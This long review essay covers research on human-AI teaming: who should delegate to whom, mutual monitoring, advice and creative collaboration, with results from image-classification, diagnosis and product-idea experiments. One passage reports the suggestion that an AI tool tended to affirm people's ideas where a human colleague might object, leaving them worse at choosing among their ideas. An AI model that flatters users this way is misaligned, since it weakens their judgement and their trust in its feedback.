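| Closest plan | A plan that keeps as many of the chief's actions as possible | Small engines and a media address |
| Conflict sets | Groups of actions that can't go together, from which the chief removes one | Small or big engines, and a post or an address |
| Plausible sets | The largest workable combinations, from which the chief picks one | For instance, big engines and a media address |

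The closest plan doesn't help here because it keeps the two actions from the first plan and drops both of the chief's additions. The other methods let the chief say which actions matter most, but a chief who has heard only about the media may not see why the engines conflict.

The chief learns facts about the task from RADAR-X, and RADAR-X learns the chief's preferences, but it never revises its own facts. If the chief correctly believed that both kinds of engine could go out, the system's explanation would still present that belief as a mistake. Responsibility is not fully shared either, because the chief answers for the final plan.

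Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations on 35 students with a simple delivery problem. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 wanted to know why the system had rejected their plan and 20 wanted a general justification. Among students who asked about their plan and then asked for more, 83% accepted the system's suggestion, compared with 42% of those who got all the information at once. The groups were small and the students chose their own explanation, so the difference may reflect which students chose each kind.

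### Predicting each other and handing over work

Partners who share a physical space often have no time for such a discussion. RADAR-X took 51 seconds to compute its explanation and about 30 seconds to work out the conflicts, which is acceptable when planning a response but far too slow when passing someone a tool.

Coordination therefore depends on prediction. In one system in the survey, a robot on an assembly task predicts where a person will move and plans a fast path that avoids them. In another, a robot fits its actions around a person's plans to help them without being asked. It might leave a first-aid kit where a colleague is about to look for one. A robot can also gesture to show what it expects the person to do next.

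A person and an AI can also hand work to each other, whereas ordinary deferral goes in only one direction. One method estimates the blind spots of both, then gives control to whichever is more capable in the current situation.

When both sides adapt at once, each can fail to predict the other, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping the same way. One of them then has to speak or take the lead.

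### Watching each other

Peers can also check each other's work, which is called *mutual monitoring*. Suppose a doctor and an AI each make ten errors in their part of a treatment plan, and each can catch six of the other's. If only the doctor checks, 14 of the 20 errors remain, compared with eight if both check. The benefit shrinks if either becomes less careful because the other is checking.

Gao and colleagues include a "mutual control" mode in ATSA, but they describe only an AI that criticises a person's behaviour against a standard. Mutual monitoring also requires the person to watch the AI, which brings the problems of attention that come with monitoring.

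Gao and colleagues claim that peers need more situation awareness than a helper does, both individually and as a team. The claim about individuals is plausible. A doctor who receives a deferred X-ray needs to understand only that case, while a doctor who shares a treatment plan with an AI must also keep track of what the AI has changed and what it will do next. But they contradict the claim about teams when they add that a team needs the same shared awareness no matter who helps whom. By that account, only the subordinate member can manage with less awareness.

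Keeping up with a partner takes time and attention away from the task, so more awareness is not always better. Gao and colleagues argue that members should focus on what matters for the current step and have predictions ready for the next one. They also warn of *process loss*, where poor coordination keeps a team below its potential.

Nobody has yet tested the claim about peers. Researchers could pause a task and ask each team member what is happening, or introduce an obstacle and see how the team responds. Gao and colleagues think neither method captures how shared awareness changes during the work.

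### Being good with an AI

Some people get much more out of a conversation with an AI than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) examined whether this is a separate skill by analysing 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered questions alone, usually three, and then answered more with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024.

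Their model gives each person two abilities:

- Pr(right alone) = σ(θ − β)
- Pr(right with AI) = σ(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with the AI, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when the AI is available. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. Separating ability from difficulty keeps people from looking less able just because they got harder questions.

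People's ability alone and their ability with the AI had a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean that the two ranked people identically. The correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise estimate. People who did well alone tended to do well with the AI, but the ranking changed. Because each person answered so few questions alone, the results describe the group and can't reliably identify who is good with an AI.

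People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Llama's help raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 24. These gains are augmentation because they are measured against the person alone. Both kinds of team also achieved synergy on average, since each beat its more accurate member, which was the person in the Llama team and the model in the GPT-4o team. The two models were 32 points apart when working alone, but the teams were about six points apart.

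Riedl and Weidmann also checked people's messages for signs that the senders were considering what the AI knew and adapting their requests to it. They call this *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for reasoning about what others know and intend. People who showed more of it tended to be more accurate when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The same person also tended to get better responses from the AI on questions where their messages showed more of it.

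This doesn't prove that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the better results. A language model scored theory of mind from the messages, and a clear, specific request could get a good answer whatever its writer was thinking. The quality of the results is also hard to judge, because the reliability of a single human rater was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people adapted to the AI but the AI did not adapt to them. Their evidence is indirect. They reason that if both sides had adapted, particular people would have done unusually well or badly on particular questions, and they found no such pattern.

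### Two field experiments with AI teammates

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can provide the benefits people usually get from a colleague. They randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. The participants spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real business problems. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

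The table gives quality and changes in positive emotions as differences, in standard deviations, from people working alone without AI.

| | Quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Giving a person with AI a human teammate barely changed average quality. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their leads over pairs without AI in top proposals (p = 0.19) and average quality (p = 0.24) could both be due to chance.

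The AI also helped people work outside their speciality. Technical staff working alone without AI proposed more technical ideas, and commercial staff more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they had AI. However, people with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas where a human colleague might object.

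The AI seems to have helped the people more than they helped it. In many proposals, more than 75% of the sentences came from the AI with little or no change. People may still have improved its work through their instructions and choices, but the experiment couldn't measure how much they added because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI more freedom to act as a partner. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Partners chatted and edited the same text and images for 40 minutes. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad, and every ten seconds it could decide whether to act. People weren't told in advance which kind of partner they had, but of those who had an agent and answered a question about it afterwards, 94.5%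 thought it was an AI.

People paired with an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people paired with each other, although the human pairs produced more in total. On a seven-point scale, the human-AI pairs' text scored 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. Their ads were also more alike. The researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference between the two groups' ads in clicks, cost per click or viewing time.

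The person and the agent both worked directly on the ads, but the person mostly gave instructions and the agent carried them out. People sent 56% more messages to an agent than to a human partner and made 73% fewer edits to the text. The agent did 58% of the text work. Ju and Aral found that coordination with an agent was "more directive than mutual". In a human pair, one person might suggest blue, the other prefer green, and the two agree to try both. Their experiment had no group of people working alone either, so it can't show whether an agent is better than no partner.

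Neither experiment lasted longer than a day. Gao and colleagues expect peer-to-peer teaming to develop over a long period, as members update their rules and goals together, so these experiments may have been too short for it to appear.

### Does conversation add anything to pooling?

People and AI can also combine their answers without talking to each other. A study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development simulated this with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. Adding one AI model to a human group improved accuracy, as did adding one person to a group of AI models. The study's five AI models together outperformed 85% of the individual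 diagnosticians, but when the models failed, a person often knew the right answer.

The advantage was clearest for open-ended diagnosis, where it especially helps if team members make different errors. Suppose two diagnosticians are each right 60% of the time, err independently and, when wrong, are equally likely to choose any of 50 wrong diagnoses. They agree on the right answer in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and on the same wrong one in only 0.3% (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 50). With a yes-or-no question, they would agree on the wrong answer in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). Real errors are less independent, but agreement on one diagnosis among many is still strong evidence that it is right.

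By talking, a person and an AI can combine clues that are not enough on their own, which they cannot do by choosing between finished answers. Riedl and Weidmann found signs of such gains on questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone. Teams were right 4.6 percentage points more often than if they had always deferred to whichever member was more likely to be right (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1).

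A stricter comparison counts a question as solved if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. On the same kind of question, people who were especially good with AI beat this standard by 7.0 points, but the interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5. This is some evidence that conversation produces right answers neither would have reached alone, mainly for skilled users.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people saw an AI's advice but couldn't reply. Those teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, whereas people working with the chatbots improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. The difference suggests that being able to reply matters, but the two datasets also differ in their questions, participants and AI systems.

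Conversation can also remove the independence that makes pooling work. Once a doctor and an AI have discussed a case, they may both make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence. People may also fail to use an AI's knowledge even when they can talk to it, as with the doctors who gained almost nothing from GPT-4. A direct test would randomly assign the same cases to pooling or conversation, with the same doctors and AI models. A team could also combine the two by recording independent answers first and then discussing only the disagreements.

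### Is an AI really a teammate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that designers should present AI as a powerful tool rather than an autonomous teammate. One reason to agree is that if a treatment plan harms a patient, the doctor may have to answer for the AI's part as well as their own, while the AI faces no consequences. Another reason is that Gao and colleagues use a definition of a team in which members work towards "shared and valued goals", and it is far from clear that an AI values anything.

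The word may also encourage unhelpful habits. In Ju and Aral's experiment, friendly and emotional messages were associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower productivity and worse ads when the partner was an AI. Messages about the task were associated with better results in teams with an AI. These are correlations, so the style of conversation may not have caused the difference, but they give little reason to treat an AI like a human colleague.

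Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that it describes what an AI contributes, not what it is. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call AI a "cybernetic teammate" because it provided some of the performance, expertise and emotional benefits of working with another person. Gao and colleagues distinguish automation, which follows its program regardless of the situation, from autonomous systems, which adapt to the situation and so work more like teammates. Their rule that a person keeps final authority partly addresses the worry about accountability.

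Calling an AI a teammate would be more justified if there were evidence that it adjusts to its partner, objects when the partner is wrong and accepts correction in return. Replacing some of a colleague's contribution is not enough, since a spreadsheet can do the work of several clerks. The agents in these experiments could take the initiative, but people mostly directed them. All used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer agents may behave more like peers. To find out, researchers would need to record who starts each correction and whether it improves the work.

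## Which direction does best on the same task?

Most studies test only one direction of help, and comparing results across them can't show which direction is better because the tasks, people and AI systems also differ. A few experiments keep the task the same and change who leads, who helps or who goes first. In the experiment that first raised the question, an AI that passed its uncertain cases to people did far better than people who could pass cases to the AI. Later experiments on other tasks found much smaller differences.

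### Who should delegate to whom?

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI sort the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, people chose one of ten categories, such as a particular breed of dog, and saw 13 example pictures of each category. The AI was an image classifier from the mid-2010s. The 449 participants were online workers who earned five cents per correct answer.

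In one group, people could either classify an image themselves or pass it to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers. In the reverse arrangement, the AI's answer counted if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, a person's answer counted.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
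| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Always picking the right answer if either had it | 89.9% |

The AI gained ten points by delegating to people, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. People who could delegate to the AI did slightly better than those who couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Those who could delegate would have scored higher if they had given every image to the AI.

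The highest possible score in both directions was 89.9%, which required the person or AI to hand the other exactly the images they would get wrong. The AI gained 10.0 of the 12.9 points available above its own score, while people gained about 2 of the 18 available above theirs.

### Why people delegated badly

People might have lacked a good rule for delegating, disliked using the AI, or been unable to tell which images they would get wrong. To test these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated freely. Another was advised to give the AI any image they weren't fully certain about. For the last group, the system automatically gave the AI every image rated below 4.

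| Group | Images passed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated far more often, so they were not reluctant to use the AI. But even enforcing the rule added only 2.7 points (p = 0.048), which left the team about level with the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked *metaknowledge*, or knowledge of which cases they could get right. Among images that at least 70% of people got right, people were more certain about the easier ones, but on harder images their certainty had no clear relation to difficulty.

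Overall, people were still right more often when they were more certain. In the free-choice group, they were right on 43% of the images they kept at the lowest level of certainty, and on 52%, 68% and 87% at the next three. The rule may have gained so little partly because images that were hard for people were also hard for the AI. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received. People would then have done better to keep the images at the third level of certainty. This estimate is rough, because some people may have claimed full certainty to keep an image, but it suggests that a good delegator needs to know its partner's weaknesses as well as its own.

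Feedback didn't help people delegate better. In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated about as often as the other half (12.4% of images against 12.0%) and were about as accurate (54.4% against 53.4%). Both groups did much worse than the earlier participants, possibly because they were paying less attention.

### Direction or self-knowledge?

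The researchers simulated the winning arrangement. The 146 participants classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used if it had passed images to people. The simulation can't show how people would react to receiving only the images that were hard for the AI. In Hemmer and colleagues' live experiment, an AI that passed images to people also beat the AI alone, but by about four points instead of ten.

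The experiment also used an AI that estimated its own accuracy well and people who did not. The AI's average estimate of its chance of being right was 76.9%, and it was right on 77 of the 100 images. To delegate well, it also needed its estimates to be higher for the images it would get right than for those it would get wrong.

The AI's confidence scores remained useful when Fügener and colleagues blurred the images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 48% for people alone. Letting the AI delegate images to people when its confidence was below 50% still raised accuracy by nine points over the AI alone. The researchers found this threshold after seeing the results, but any threshold below 95% would have beaten both the AI and people alone.

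These results support letting whichever team member is better at recognizing its own limits delegate. They are weaker evidence that the AI should always delegate. An experienced radiologist who knows which scans are hard might delegate better than an AI that is confident when it is wrong.

It is also unclear whether a current language model would delegate as well as the old classifier. The classifier gives each category a score that researchers can compare with past results. A language model that writes a diagnosis gives no such score, and any confidence it expresses in words may not match its accuracy. The agents that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 often failed to ask for facts they needed. That result concerns recognising missing information rather than predicting whether an answer is right, but it is still a reason to test how well a model can assess its own accuracy before letting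 it decide which cases people see.

Better metaknowledge would not solve every problem on the human side. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described two experiments in which people gave an AI too little weight. In one, the main cause was fact-checkers' overconfidence. In the other, more than 225 radiologists accurately judged how well they read X-rays but still gave the AI's readings too little weight. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not change their average accuracy.

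### Taking over, advising or staying out

A team can also change who helps whom from one image to the next. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) worked out when an AI should replace people, advise them or leave them alone. They used data from a 2019 experiment with the same classifier, which again got 77 of 100 images right. In that experiment, 146 people classified images alone and 160 saw the AI's suggestion for each image.

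The table shows their simulated gains over giving each image to one unaided person. The accuracies follow from the AI's known score.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.9 | 77% |
| AI advises one person on every image | 11.7 | 80% |
| Best mix of arrangements | 19.5 | 88% |

People who received the AI's advice did better than the AI alone, but people who delegated to the AI in the other experiment did not. In both cases the AI was making up for the person's weaknesses. A possible explanation is that people who see the AI's answer can recognise when it is right, while people who delegate have to guess in advance whether the AI will do better. The two experiments had different participants, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

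The best mix depended on how certain the AI was. When there were enough people for one judgment per image, the AI classified the 64 easiest images alone and advised one person on each of the next 16. Groups of about four people classified the 20 hardest without the AI's advice.

Trend lines that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted to the data show why advice can do harm on hard images. The table gives the accuracy these lines predict at three levels of AI certainty.

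| AI's certainty | One person alone | One person with advice | Five people alone | Five people with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 46% | 71% | 46% |
| 60% | 63% | 68% | 78% | 70% |
| 90% | 72% | 91% | 86% | 94% |

When the AI is only 30% certain, its advice is usually wrong and makes a person less accurate. It also removes the benefit of asking more people. Five people working alone make different mistakes, so together they do much better than one, but if they have all seen the same wrong answer, they tend to repeat it. When the AI is 90% certain, one person with its advice is only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI is likely to be alone, so that person's time adds little accuracy.

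Fügener, Walzner and Gupta also derive when advice is worth giving. For a particular kind of task, let p_A and p_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right. Let r be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts right advice, and s the chance that a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. If the AI and the person make their errors independently within that kind of task, a person with advice is right with probability

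p_A · [p_H + r(1 − p_H)] + (1 − p_A) · p_H(1 − s).

Comparing this with p_H and p_A shows that advice beats both the person alone and the AI alone when

s/r < [p_A/(1 − p_A)] ÷ [p_H/(1 − p_H)] < (1 − s)/(1 − r).

The middle term is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If it is too low, wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. If it is too high, the person rejects too many right answers. Suppose the AI is right 77% of the time and the person 72%, and the person accepts 60% of the right advice that would correct them and 30% of the wrong advice that would mislead them. The middle term is 1.3, between the limits of 0.5 and 1.75, and the person with advice is right 80% of the time. If the AI improves to 90% and the person accepts advice at the same rates, the middle term rises to 3.5. The person with advice is then right only 85% of the time, less often than the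 AI alone.

In the simulation, too, the best arrangement depended on who was stronger. Where the AI was far better than people, using it alone gained 25.9 points and the mix gained 25.6. Where people were better, using the AI alone lost 8.2 points, while the mix gained 6.8. Across all the data, the mix gained 19.5 points. Replacing people with the AI added 16.9, moving the freed people to other images added 3.0, and the advice itself subtracted 0.4.

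Telling people how certain the AI was hardly changed the results. Another 152 people saw this information and followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice slightly less often.

### Who should lead creative work?

Creative work has no single right answer, and the person who leads may care about more than the quality of the result. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the UK to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. They randomly assigned people to work without AI or in one of four ways with GPT-4.1:

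- **Model-led:** the person wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model developed it into a full proposal that the person could edit.
- **Questions:** the model offered facts and analogies, then asked questions to help the person develop an idea.
- **Suggestions:** the model offered alternative ideas and ways to improve them, and the person did the rewriting.
- **Free chat:** the person used the model however they liked.

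In the model-led group, the AI did most of the work and the person supplied a starting point and a final check. In the groups where the AI helped with questions or suggestions, the person did the work. Four experts from a car maker's innovation department rated the ideas. A computer measured the diversity of each group's ideas by how much the texts differed.

| | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
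|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |

Having the model lead the work and having it ask people questions both improved the quality of ideas compared with using no AI, while suggestions and free chat made no clear difference. Model-led ideas scored 0.15 points higher than those developed through questions, but the ratings varied so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. The people who answered questions produced more varied ideas and felt more strongly that the ideas were their own, but they also found the work harder.

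Maier and colleagues read a sample of 20 conversations from each AI group. In the model-led group, 90% of people had accepted the model's version without developing it further. People who answered questions contributed much more. One suggested using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a security system after learning that the cameras work in the dark.

A second experiment with 640 people tested whether the results held for another task, inventing a product for students that would cost less than £40. Model-led work and questions each improved quality by about half a standard deviation (0.50 and 0.49), and questions again gave people a stronger sense of ownership. A model-led version with several rounds produced ideas about as varied as those developed through questions, so the loss of variety may come from having the model rewrite an idea in one go rather than from letting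 it lead.

Quality ratings may also not measure what a company cares about. When students rated how likely they were to buy the products, ideas the model had rewritten in one go averaged 2.24, ideas from people without AI averaged 2.34, and ideas developed through questions averaged 2.51.

The results show augmentation, but they can't show synergy because neither experiment had the AI work alone. The model might have achieved some of the model-led group's success without a person.

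### Does it matter who answers first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which doctors and an AI diagnosed cases. They gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI could also write a summary comparing the two opinions and criticising each diagnosis, and the doctors could discuss the case with it.

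| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI in either order than with ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that matters most for treatment. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, although the gaps were too small to show that the doctors made its answers worse.

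The trial tests whether the doctor or the AI should go first, not which should help the other, because in both groups the AI helped a doctor who made the final decision. It also shows that an AI's second opinion may not be independent, which makes the AI less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, but the AI had instructions to analyse the case separately. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

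Even so, second opinions helped more often than they hurt. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

A team can avoid this problem by keeping the two opinions separate. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose all three are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%, and the second person settles 80% of those disagreements correctly. The procedure is therefore right about 90% of the time, the same as a majority vote among three such people.

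On six sets of real decisions, including medical diagnoses, deepfakes and forecasts, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports accuracy up to ten points higher than a human majority vote, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The comparison is with groups of people, so it doesn't show that independent answers beat either order in Everett and colleagues' trial.

### Where the results agree and conflict

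The table shows the main comparisons. The best single score is the higher of the two scores that the person and the AI got working alone.

| Task | Arrangement | Direction | Team | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Person delegates to AI | AI complements human | 74.0% | 77.0% (AI) |
| Images | Person delegates by an enforced rule | AI complements human | 77.5% | 77.0% (AI) |
| Images | AI delegates to person | Human complements AI | 87.0% | 77.0% (AI) |
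| Images, 2019 data | AI advises person | AI complements human | 80% | 77% (AI) |
| Images, 2019 data | Best mix | Varies by image | 88% | 77% (AI) |
| Uses for car parts | Model develops the idea | Human complements AI | 3.11 | 2.68 (person; AI not tested) |
| Uses for car parts | Model asks questions | AI complements human | 2.96 | 2.68 (person; AI not tested) |
| Diagnosis | AI answers first | AI complements human | 85% | 87% (AI) |
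| Diagnosis | Doctor answers first | AI complements human | 82% | 87% (AI) |

The mix's 88% is not directly comparable with the 87% for an AI that delegates, because the mix used several people on each hard image.

People gained little when they had to decide for themselves how to use the AI. Free delegation barely improved image classification, free chat barely improved creative ideas, and ordinary access to GPT-4 barely improved diagnosis in an earlier trial with the same medical cases. Everett and colleagues credit their better results to the way they organised the work, though their doctors also had more experience with AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, dividing up the work was also associated with more synergy. But organising the work is not enough if the rule is poor, as with the enforced delegation rule.

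Direction mattered more in some studies than in others. It made a 13-point difference when people and the AI delegated images to each other, but little or no difference to the quality of creative ideas. One likely reason is that the classifier could identify the images it would get wrong, and people were often right on those. The creative task did not test this kind of delegation, because both groups worked on every idea with the AI.

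None of these studies compares all three directions. Maier and colleagues' free chat and Everett and colleagues' exchange of criticism partly resemble peer-to-peer teams, but in neither did the person and the AI share responsibility for the result. A full comparison would give the same cases to similar people in each direction, and also test the person and the AI alone. It would also have to measure people's time, because a person works on every case when the AI advises but only some when it delegates.

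## How should a team choose a direction, and when should it switch?

The best direction for a team depends on how often each member is wrong and whether anyone can tell which cases will go wrong. Both can change when developers update the AI or people gain or lose skill, so the team may have to switch direction.

### From fixed lists to changing roles

Engineers used to divide work by listing what people and machines each do better. Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the best-known list in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They considered people better at recognising patterns, improvising and using judgment, and machines better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work and doing several things at once. Such lists go out of date. Image classifiers, for example, now recognise some patterns better than people do.

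A whole task is also too large to assign as one unit. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four functions, which *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree. For example, an X-ray system might measure every shadow automatically but leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

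Gao and colleagues object that both approaches fix the division of work in advance. In ATSA, a team can instead move between five modes that the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc described in 2013. The last column shows the directions of help that Gao and colleagues' descriptions suggest for these modes, though they don't make the matches themselves.

| Mode | What happens | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The AI only helps the person perceive things | AI complements human |
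| Mutual control | The AI criticises the person's actions against a standard | AI complements human |
| Shared control | Both act on the same thing at once, such as a steering wheel | Peer-to-peer |
| Function delegation | The AI takes over one function and the person keeps the rest | AI complements human, or human complements AI if the person monitors that function |
| Full automation | The AI does everything and nobody needs to step in | None |

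None of the modes describes deferral, in which an AI passes its hard cases to a person. A team that uses deferral would have to switch between full automation and human work from case to case.

### When does a monitor help?

Suppose an AI makes errors at rate e. A monitor corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. The team's error rate is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

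The first term is the errors that the monitor misses, and the second is the errors that the monitor adds. The monitor makes the results more accurate only if

e · d > (1 − e) · f,

which is human correction expressed as rates. The break-even error rate is f/(d + f). The table uses invented figures of d = 50% and f = 3%.

| AI's error rate | Errors removed per 100 cases | Errors added per 100 cases | Error rate with monitor |
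|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 2.7 | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7% |
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5% |

The monitor is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the monitor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake, until the AI does better alone.

Checking also takes the monitor's time. If the time needed to check one case is worth c errors, the monitor is worth having only if e · d − (1 − e) · f > c. With c = 0.01, the break-even rate rises from 5.7% to about 7.5%.

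With an accurate AI, avoiding wrong corrections can matter more than catching extra errors. Reducing the share of right answers that people spoil (f) from 3% to 1% lowers the break-even rate to 2%, while raising the share of errors they correct (d) from 50% to 90% lowers it only to 3.2%. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show the same trade-off, although those doctors read every case before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologists in the knee study corrected 66% of the AI's errors but spoiled 20% of its right answers. At those rates, they could help only an AI that was wrong more than 23% of the time, and theirs was wrong 20% of the time. The endoscopists in the colorectal study corrected only 42% of errors but spoiled 5.5% of right answers. Their break-even rate was about 12%, well below their AI's error rate of 27%.

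### What changes as the AI improves

When checking every case no longer helps, a person may still help by checking only the cases the AI finds hardest. Suppose the AI with a 4% error rate can flag the hardest fifth of its cases, and that it is wrong on 12% of those and 2% of the rest. If the same monitor checks only the flagged cases, and performs as well on them as on others, the team's error rate falls to 3.3%, whereas it rises to 4.9% if the monitor checks every case. The monitor also has only a fifth as many cases to check. As an AI improves, a team may therefore do well to move from monitoring towards deferral, if the AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

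The monitor's behaviour may change too. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a mathematical model of work with AI, people choose how much effort to make. In one version, their effort drops suddenly when the AI's reliability passes

(β − γ)/β,

where γ is the cost of effort and β can be read as the value of effort when the AI fails. If effort costs 1 and is worth 5 when the AI fails, people stop trying once the AI is more than 80% reliable.

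A drop like this could make a team less accurate after an AI upgrade. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and the monitor responds by checking less, so that d falls from 50% to 10% and f from 3% to 1%. The team's error rate then rises from 7.7% to 8.1%.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) show that mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. In their model, a more capable AI can lower the team's performance if people overestimate it. If people underestimate it, the team still improves, but much more slowly. A designer therefore needs to measure both the AI's accuracy and how accurate people think it is.

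How long a person remains useful also depends on what they know that the AI doesn't. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), someone who combines their own information with the AI's perfectly always adds something, however good the AI becomes. But someone who ignores the overlap between their information and the AI's counts the same evidence twice, so a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the two do together. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. A doctor who has examined the patient may therefore remain useful for longer than one who sees only the same scan as the AI.

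Whether a person or an AI should do one step of a job can depend on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that let an AI do several steps in a row and check only the result. If the AI does each of four steps correctly 95% of the time, independently, the chain succeeds 81% of the time and needs one check instead of four. It may be worth giving the AI a middle step that a person does slightly better, because this saves a handover and a check. Small improvements in the AI can therefore change nothing for a while, until one more justifies reorganising several steps at once.

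All four papers rely on theory, so they show how a better AI could change the best arrangement, but not how often it does.

### Choosing from people's measured responses

Testing every possible arrangement would take too long. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that a designer can predict many of the results by measuring only how often people are right at each level of AI confidence when they can see that confidence. The AI should decide wherever it would be right more often than a person who can see its confidence.

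They tried this on fact-checking. In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates to match how often such statements were true. The table shows the measured pattern at three estimates.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI right | Person who sees the estimate right | Who should decide |
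|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

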